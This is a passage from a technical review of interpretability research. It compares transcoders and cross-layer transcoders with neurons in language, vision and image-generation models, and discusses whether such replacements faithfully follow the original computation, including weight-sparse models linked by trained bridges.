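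Transcoder features represent some concepts that single neurons do not. The researchers looked for features that detect common word pairs such as "social security". For 75.6% of 1,500 pairs, the text that most strongly activated the chosen transcoder feature contained the pair, compared with almost none for neurons. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", it used three neurons that each had several meanings. The transcoder combined small groups of neurons into clearer "red" features.

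Addition in Llama-3.1-8B, however, relied mostly on the neuron features. Removing their contributions lowered accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%. An explanation built on such features is easier to trust because the original model contains the parts it describes, but a researcher could have studied the neurons directly.

### Vision transformers and an image generator

Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, tested full replacement in the image half of CLIP. This model has twelve layers and classifies a picture by comparing the class token's final vector with text descriptions of the classes. The table shows accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes for a version with 32-pixel patches, which scores 80.4% when intact.

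| MLPs replaced | Class token only | All tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Last two | 80.7% | 80.6% |
| Last five | 80.7% | 80.4% |
| Last nine | 80.8% | 75.4% |
| All twelve | 80.9% | 68.9% |

Only the right-hand column tests full replacement, because when only the class token is replaced, the original MLPs still process all 49 image patches, and attention can pass their results to the class token. The cross-layer transcoder explained about 90% of the variance in the MLPs' outputs, but replacing all of them still lowered accuracy by 11.5 percentage points. Per-layer transcoders did slightly better, at 70.1%, so cross-layer features did not show the advantage they had in Anthropic's language model.

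A version of CLIP with smaller patches was easier to replace. With JumpReLU, the transcoder explained about 95% of the variance, and full replacement lowered accuracy only from 84.3% to 83.1%.

In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) applied circuit tracing to FLUX.1, which generates an image by removing noise over several steps. The version they studied has 19 blocks that process text and image separately, followed by 38 that process them together. They trained 32 transcoders, one for text and one for the image in each of the first 16 blocks. Each transcoder also receives the current denoising step, because the activations change as noise is removed. As in language models, the local replacement model matches the original by construction. To alter a feature, they replaced only the MLP containing it with a transcoder, so these experiments don't test full replacement.

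One experiment tests whether the attribution graphs identify useful features. FLUX.1 often draws a stop sign in red even when the prompt asks for a white one. On eight such prompts, the intact model produced the requested colour in 36% of pictures, and suppressing one red feature raised this to 56%. Suppressing three more features chosen from the attribution graph raised it to 82%. Choosing instead the three features most often active together with the red feature gave 77%, which is not a significant difference. However, suppressing the features chosen from the graph destroyed the object less often, in 14% of pictures compared with 22%.

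These interventions multiplied activations by −80, far outside their normal range. In graphs for image features, features accounted for 46% of the input being explained and error terms for 30%, which left much of the computation unexplained.

### The same output by a different mechanism

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that even a transcoder with no error on its training data might compute the outputs differently from the original MLPs, and so could be badly wrong on unfamiliar text. To reduce this risk, they train on varied text and match every layer's output instead of only the final one.

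The sparsity penalty can push cross-layer transcoders toward shortcuts that skip steps in the original model's computation. Suppose one MLP writes 1 to a "Copenhagen" coordinate, and the next MLP reads that coordinate and writes 1 to a "Denmark" coordinate. A faithful transcoder needs two features, one in each layer. But a single feature in the earlier layer could write both values, so the later layer would need no feature. Both versions reconstruct the outputs perfectly. With c and λ set to 1, the sparsity penalty is 2 tanh(1) ≈ 1.52 for the faithful version and tanh(√2) ≈ 0.89 for the shortcut, so training favors the shortcut.

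A researcher can distinguish the original model from the shortcut by erasing the Copenhagen coordinate between the two layers. The original model then no longer writes Denmark, but the shortcut still does. In two open cross-layer transcoders, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron (correlations from −0.59 to −0.93). They regard this as preliminary evidence that the cross-layer connections don't follow the original computation.

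Training the substitute end to end, on the whole model's predictions, answers the objection less well. It can correct errors that accumulate between layers, but it would not remove the Copenhagen shortcut, because the shortcut already produces a perfect final output. It may also be hard to do, since Draye and colleagues got unstable, noisy results when they optimised the replacement score directly. The correction that Shabalin and Piotrowski trained on predictions is safer in this respect because it keeps the original neurons and changes only how their combined output enters the residual stream.

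OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers, published in 2025, have nearly all their weights set to zero, so each neuron connects to only a few others. Researchers can therefore trace the complete circuit for a simple task, and they avoid having to explain a dense MLP after training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists weight-sparse training among methods that make a model interpretable by design.

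The OpenAI researchers connect such a model to an existing dense one by training bridges, which are small maps at each layer that convert the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and back. They train the bridges to match activations and to keep predictions accurate when the computation starts in one model and finishes in the other. Researchers can then change a readable part of the sparse model, use a bridge to apply the change to the dense model, and check whether the dense model's output changes as expected.

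These mixed networks are stitched networks, so the concerns about stitching apply. The sparse model's circuit is real, but a trained bridge might translate between two different mechanisms, and the mixed network could still predict accurately. Interventions that the bridge was not trained on would give stronger evidence that the mechanisms match, especially if they predicted the effects of intermediate steps as well as the final output.
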